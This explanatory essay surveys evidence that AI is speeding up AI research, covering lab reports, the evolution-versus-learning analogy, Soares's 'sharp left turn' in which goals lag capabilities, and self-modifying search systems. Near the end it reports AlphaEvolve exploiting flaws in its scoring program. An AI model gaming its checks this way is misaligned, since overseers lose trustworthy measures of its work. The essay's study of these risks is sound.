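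Employees who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up one person's tasks does not speed up a company by as much. If both figures were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals led to a twofold gain for the models, as one would expect if experiments and decisions limit the pace.

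The most relevant evidence is secret. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and McCandlish said that explaining what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. So outsiders cannot tell how much the models helped to find better training methods. The secrecy is also relevant to Hanson's point, because a company would have little reason to hide its methods if rivals could not use them.

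### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI published a different measure in November. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

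*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

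This looks much more like an explosion than Anthropic's doubling does, but machines seem to have caused little of it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. Similarly, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written from outside OpenAI, suggests that the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the loss fell steeply because a delay had ended, and it should fall more slowly when the backlog runs out.

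Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact but thinks it possible. He also notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

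Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after this stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So capability improved during the flat part of OpenAI's curve from 2023 to 2025, and the sharp bend exaggerates how abruptly it changed. Loss also cannot fall below some unknown floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and OpenAI expects that ever smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. A straight line in loss could therefore correspond to either slow or explosive growth in capability.

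One sentence in OpenAI's post does describe machines improving the searcher. OpenAI reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" for its most recent models, but does not say what they were or how much they helped. It thinks an avalanche of AI discoveries in training methods, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. The comparison may be optimistic, because a model can check a proof without running an expensive experiment. OpenAI concedes that research on training relies more on experiments, but points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

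### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and that agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

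DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, so the laboratory reported no acceleration. But a comparison that cannot distinguish a 30% speed-up from none is weak evidence that none occurred. The figures do show that machines can write most of the code without making progress anything like four times as fast, the speed-up someone might expect if people had only a quarter of the work left to do.

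Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different impression six weeks later. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that he told the Financial Times self-improvement was driving the Gemini models' recent gains. Both accounts could be true, since he was also speaking of models newer than Argon. But he gave no figures and did not explain how the self-improvement worked. According to Xataka, he also credited investments the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change.

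DeepMind has one well-documented case of a machine improving the searcher. In 2025 its AlphaEvolve system, which uses Gemini to write and test programs, found a way to make one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut the total training time by about 1%. A 23% gain in speed saves nearly a fifth of the time a calculation takes, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

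METR's July test tried to measure this ability directly. Volunteers in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast version. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people seemed to need about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The contest's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many were not very original. All six models were out of date by November, when OpenAI described the design contributions of their successors.

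## Whether training an AI resembles evolution or learning

Natural selection is a slow process that produced a faster one, learning within an animal's lifetime. Forecasts that draw on this history depend on which of the two AI training resembles. If training resembles natural selection, a fast learner could still emerge inside a trained model and outpace the training that produced it, as human culture outpaced genetic change. If training resembles learning within a lifetime, the fast learner already exists, developers already keep what it learns, and the jump in capability may be over. *What role should evolutionary analogies play*, a survey of these arguments, warns that many of the comparisons on both sides may be quite weak.

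### Two ways a language model learns

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. Developers usually set them by gradient descent. A program gives the network some text, measures how badly it predicts the next token, and calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the helpful direction:

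new value = old value − k × (slope of the error for that parameter),

where k is a learning rate. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Natural selection has no slopes to follow. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection tests only whole organisms.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule for conditioning is gradient descent with one parameter. If the error is ½(λ − V)², its slope with respect to V is −(λ − V), so one step with learning rate k changes V by k(λ − V), as in the rule. In this respect, training an AI resembles learning within a lifetime.

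But a trained language model can also learn without any change to its parameters. If a prompt defines a few invented words, the model can use them correctly in its reply. Researchers call this in-context learning. It emerged in training, without anyone programming it, because earlier parts of a text often help to predict later parts. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described training as an outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, which fits the comparison of training with evolution.

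| | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slow outer search | Gradient descent | Researchers who improve the code |
| Fast inner learner | In-context learning | Gradient descent |
| How long the inner learner's results last | Until the conversation ends, unless something saves them | As long as anyone keeps the parameters |
| Counterpart of human culture | Some way of keeping what models learn in use | Already here, since developers copy parameters and reuse data |

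### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that an AI system will at some point begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn", and his main precedent is human evolution. Humans reached the Moon although their ancestors were not selected for skill at rocket engineering. He adds that humans caused a sharp jump in the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo that other animals had set.

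Soares also predicts that the system's goals will not keep up with its abilities, a point he repeated in his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. Humans did not start eating for the sake of reproduction even when they became able to reason about it. He explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because the same logic underlies them all. He sees nothing comparable that would correct a system's goals towards the ones its developers want.

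This differs from the argument about self-improving machines. Soares says that self-improvement is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but that humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

He mentions several objections. One, close to Christiano's, is that natural selection was not optimising very intelligently. Another is that culture caused the human jump and cannot be invented twice. He does not answer them, and writes that he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it.

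### Pope's gap in speed

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) developed the objection about culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for every one made by natural selection. In most species all that learning is lost when the animal dies, but if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned to the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, human progress sped up because culture began to preserve what brains had already been learning quickly, not because brains suddenly became much better.

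The figure of 100,000 depends on equating one update to a brain with one generation of selection, although the two have no common unit. If each update gained one bit, and selection could gain the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues allow in their example, the ratio would fall to about 200. That would still be a large jump, so Pope's explanation doesn't depend on the exact number.

Pope argues that AI training has no such gap. Developers put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result, rather than running a learner for billions of steps, deleting it, and then making one small change to the design. He cites a method closer to evolution's arrangement, with 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computing and got about the same performance.

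Developers do train each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste that culture ended. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If each run is five times as large as the last, all the earlier runs together used

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. Recovering every past calculation would therefore add only a quarter to the current run, which is nothing like the gain humans got from culture.

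Pope also disputes the lesson about goals, arguing that each child learns afresh, so someone who grows up with ice cream has, in effect, trained on ice cream. A person alive today is therefore not a Stone Age person moved to a new environment. Soares's comparison would need a single trained system that behaves well in one setting and badly in another.

He does not rule out rapid progress, since AI systems could take over AI research or gather new data for themselves much faster than human scientists do. But he expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks developers could study both in advance with existing systems.

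### How much the human case still counts

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to the claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI. He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their descendants, everyone would take human history as a sign that AI will develop gradually and keep its intended goals. Since that history would have been evidence for one side, the actual history must be at least some evidence for the other. This is correct, but the evidence may be weak. The more fully a special cause explains the jump in human capabilities, the less evidence the jump provides about systems without that cause.

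Mowshowitz also thinks the cause of such a jump may be present in AI development. AI systems that work on AI research resemble people who work out how to teach others, and systems that prepare training data resemble adults who prepare lessons for children. He asks why many copies of a human-level researcher, running at machine speed, would not accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. One answer is that experiments take time, but that limits the speed of the jump and doesn't rule it out.

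Another objection, from a reader of Pope's essay, is that if culture explains why modern humans outstripped other hominins, something else has to explain why farming societies later outstripped other human groups. Pope could reply that farming supported more people, who could keep and improve more skills, as in Henrich's model. But population size would then matter as well as the ability to pass skills on, and AI systems could have a large population because they are easy to copy.

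Pope's argument also depends on knowing what started cumulative culture. Chimpanzees learn skills from one another, so social learning probably existed long before humans. Researchers still dispute whether better copying, better reasoning or larger groups then allowed culture to accumulate. Until they settle this, nobody can be sure that AI development has already used up the same opportunity.

### Byrnes and the learner that stops

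Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, also rejects the comparison with evolution, yet he expects a sharp left turn. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, divides the comparison into three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's:

- People will run an automatic search that finds another algorithm.
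- The search will do most of the design work, so people will not understand how the result operates.
- The result will be intelligent by itself, without the search still running.

Byrnes thinks at least one of these will be false. Automatic search suits programs that are quick to run but too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and works by a few simple principles, so people are better placed to design it. People wrote all the well-known learning algorithms, just as the Wright brothers designed a wing without an evolutionary search. He therefore compares the genome to the code that researchers write, and lifetime learning to training.

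In-context learning fits Byrnes's argument poorly, because gradient descent, not a programmer, produced it. He acknowledged this in 2021 but doubted that it was the kind of learning an AGI would need. The exception has become more important since then, because language models now do much of their work by reasoning at length within a context.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that Pope's conclusion doesn't follow even if training is lifetime learning. Progress needs people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on how ideas pass between people and neglects how people generate and select them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and only their own sense of which ideas fit together. Byrnes argues that this sense works in any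 subject, while AI systems had learned to go beyond their data mainly where something outside them could check the answers, such as the rules of chess or a program that verifies proofs.

He illustrates the point with Ev, a fictional demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a learning brain and drives such as hunger and pain, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, the brains are much the same, but people drink cola, take drugs that suppress hunger, and use contraception. Her design worked in the world where she tested it, but people kept changing that world because they never stopped learning. Ev stands for AI developers, and the 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI systems learn without close supervision.

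One reader replied that each generation of models has been only somewhat better than the last, so developers should get plenty of warning. Byrnes answered that this progress came from people supplying more computing and better training, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains. He sees the sharp left turn as the change from models that people improve to models that keep improving their own knowledge. He guesses that this change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

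Part of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Machines can evidently generate and select ideas very well in mathematics, though ideas are also easiest to check there. Whether machines can accumulate ideas is a separate question, because a model that finds a proof is no better at the next problem unless someone trains it on the result or gives it the proof to read. If accumulation is the missing step, training can resemble lifetime learning and the jump can still be to come, because the learning mostly stops when training ends.

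### Counting evolution's calculations

The two comparisons also suggest very different amounts of computing. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. One of its six estimates starts from a human lifetime, and another from the whole of animal evolution.

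To estimate the computation in a human lifetime of learning, Cotra assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. That gives 10^24 operations. She then multiplied by a thousand, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language. This gave a median of 10^27, which she raised to about 10^28 because nobody had yet built such a system with the computing already available.

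For evolution, she assumed that the typical animal since the first neurons was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, that is 10^25 operations a second, or a total of 10^41 over roughly 10^16 seconds.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012 by counting insects. They multiplied 10^19 insects by 100,000 neurons each, then by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. They concluded that a computer would need to do between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year. The lower figure appears to be a mistake. The simplest neuron models they mention need about one operation a second per neuron, so their method gives 10^34. Over a year, the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total.

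| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Human brain from birth to age 32, by Cotra's estimate | 10^24 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10^27 |
| All animal brains in evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 |
| All animal brains in evolution, by Shulman and Bostrom's method | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run it knew of. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from The New York Times, as repeated in Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101* (2026). By that figure, training GPT-6 Astra took about as many operations as a thousand human lifetimes, or 100 seconds of evolution at Cotra's rate. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach 10^41 operations in another 20 years.

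Nobody would have to copy evolution that exactly. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems, and population sizes depended on the food supply, not on search efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would bring the lower end of their corrected range down to 3 × 10^16 operations, less than the 1.8 × 10^19 that OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show when machines would match what evolution produced.

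Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used may not be an upper limit on what training an AI would take. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the estimate counts the computation done by nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate an environment for them, which nature provided for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment could be much simpler than nature, perhaps a set of reasoning tests. Cotra gave a 10% chance that even as much computation as her estimate for evolution would be too little with the methods of 2020.

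### What Cotra's forecast got right and wrong

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computing would keep making AI better, and with roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. But her forecast centred on the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about 20 years too late. Her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition and expected training efficiency, measured by the computing needed for a given result, to rise about 30% each year. It actually about tripled each year.

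Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander describes human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude away, which would take 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

The success of the method is little evidence for either comparison with biology. Cotra put most weight on three other estimates, which combined the size of the human brain with the amount of data that artificial networks need. Alexander reports that keeping only the middle one of these would hardly change the forecast. (He also gives the evolution estimate as 10^45, while Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

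Recent models provide an imperfect test. After six years of threefold annual gains, one operation in 2026 achieves about as much as 730 did in 2020, so GPT-6 Astra's training corresponds to roughly 7 × 10^29 operations by the standards Cotra used. That exceeds her median for the lifetime estimate, but the world economy has not begun to grow ten times as fast, which is the sort of change she meant by transformation. The training total is also less than a hundred-billionth of her evolution estimate, so machines did not need to repeat evolution's search to do advanced mathematics and programming.

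Language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved and whose culture had already worked out much of what the text contains. None of the budgets in the table includes that work, so they don't show that evolution's search was mostly wasted.

### Pretraining in place of evolution

In autumn 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three prominent researchers, and each gave a different answer about what corresponds to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

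The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton thought that training a model to imitate text has no counterpart in nature, because animals learn from what happens when they act, without being shown the correct response. He argued that a model trained this way has no goal in the world, so there is no basis for judging whether what it did was right. He wanted AI to learn continually from its own experience instead.

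Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that animals don't begin from nothing either, since a zebra can run soon after birth. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, and Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which learning by reward can work. Unlike evolution, pretraining also fills a model with facts, which a genome is too small to hold. Karpathy suspected that models rely on this knowledge too much, and he wanted to remove much of it while keeping their problem-solving ability.

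Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, said that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood but differs greatly from each. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply. Evolution could have prepared people to see and move, but algebra and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people specifically for them. People still learn these from few examples, which Sutskever took as a sign that they have a better way of learning, beyond any inherited knowledge.

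His argument weakens the idea that people start with the right facts, but it leaves evolution with the most important role. If people have a better way of learning than AI models do, natural selection probably produced it, and pretraining has not yet produced one as good. That favours Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution, especially his description of pretraining as a "crappy" version of it.

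Patel's interview with Karpathy also included a figure that looks like the gap Pope said AI training lacks. Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters take up about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, some 35 million times as much.

But that ratio compares storage space, not what the model has learned. Llama 3 chooses among about 128,000 possible tokens, so a new token can add at most 17 bits of information, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes is computed from what the model already had. Counting 17 bits instead reduces the ratio from 35 million to about 240. The model still keeps far more detail about its current prompt than about an average page of its training data.

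### Keeping what a model learns

Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever agreed that models of the time were poor at continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. Whether training is compared to evolution or to learning, continual learning is the closest thing to what culture did for humans, because it would preserve results beyond the situation that produced them.

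The obvious way for a model to keep learning is to continue gradient descent on whatever it encounters. This often damages what it already knows, because it changes parameters that old abilities depend on. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, and its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the few memory entries that the new facts used most, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%.

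In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT let a model write its own study notes and then train on them. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But when it learned many passages one after another, it forgot the earlier ones.

A method that Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026 connects the two kinds of learning. One copy of a model gets a worked example in its prompt and performs better through in-context learning. The method then trains a second copy, without the example, to respond as the first does. This turns the temporary improvement into a lasting change in the parameters. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

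These experiments used small models and short sequences of lessons, so they show that the step is possible, but not that it can continue for years. AI agents also often preserve knowledge without changing any parameters, by saving notes and working programs to files that later sessions can read, much as people do in writing. Notes keep facts well, but a reader has to find the right note and understand it every time, and many human skills are hard to write down.

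### Mutations from a language model

Some recent systems combine evolution and learning so closely that the question of which one they resemble has no single answer. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which sped up part of Gemini's training. A user gives it a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores.
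2. A language model reads them and proposes changes.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. The database keeps promising versions as parents for later ones.

This is variation, inheritance and selection, except that the mutations come from a model that has read a great deal of code and mathematics.

DeepMind announced the system in May 2025. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. In November, the mathematicians Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues reported a larger trial on 67 problems, in which the system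 again matched the best known result on most and beat it on several.

In DeepMind's tests, the system did worse on two tasks when it always started from the original program instead of building on its successes. It also did worse when it used only a smaller language model. Both selection and the quality of the mutations therefore contributed to its performance.

Better mutations greatly reduce the number of trials needed. FunSearch, a similar DeepMind system from 2023, drew millions of samples from a weaker model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. In September 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve system had found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 samples.

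The language model's contribution can be measured in bits. Suppose random changes succeed with probability p₀ and the model's proposals succeed with probability p₁. Finding a success takes log₂(1/p₀) bits in total, of which selection supplies log₂(1/p₁) and the model's knowledge supplies the remaining log₂(p₁/p₀). If an improvement requires ten particular characters, each from 95 possibilities, random typing finds it once in about 6 × 10^19 attempts, which is 66 bits. If the model proposes it once in a thousand attempts, selection supplies 10 bits and the model 56.

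Vinge and the young Yudkowsky contrasted evolution, which has to try everything in reality, with minds, which can foresee results. The difference is one of degree, in how much is left to selection. Random mutation leaves everything to it. Sexual recombination leaves slightly less, because it draws on genes that have already survived. The Wright brothers knew enough to test wings rather than random shapes, but they still needed many trials. AlphaEvolve's proposals are also partly informed and partly guesses, as Campbell thought human ideas were.

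AlphaEvolve relies on a program to score answers, so it can work only on problems where a computer can judge them. Tao and colleagues found that it was good at exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Other systems apply the same method to the program that runs the search. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of the versions that work. After 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard set of software repairs had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compares several solutions. But the language model that generated the changes stayed the same throughout, so the part that did most of the reasoning was still what Yudkowsky would call protected.

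TTT-Discover, a system that researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere published in January 2026, removes that protection. It searches for better solutions much as AlphaEvolve does, but after each round it also uses gradient descent to make the language model more likely to propose changes like those that scored well. With an open model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve's result for an old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers designed this training to solve one problem at a time, not to make the model better at others. Although the solution it found was permanent, most of what the model learned was of no use afterwards.
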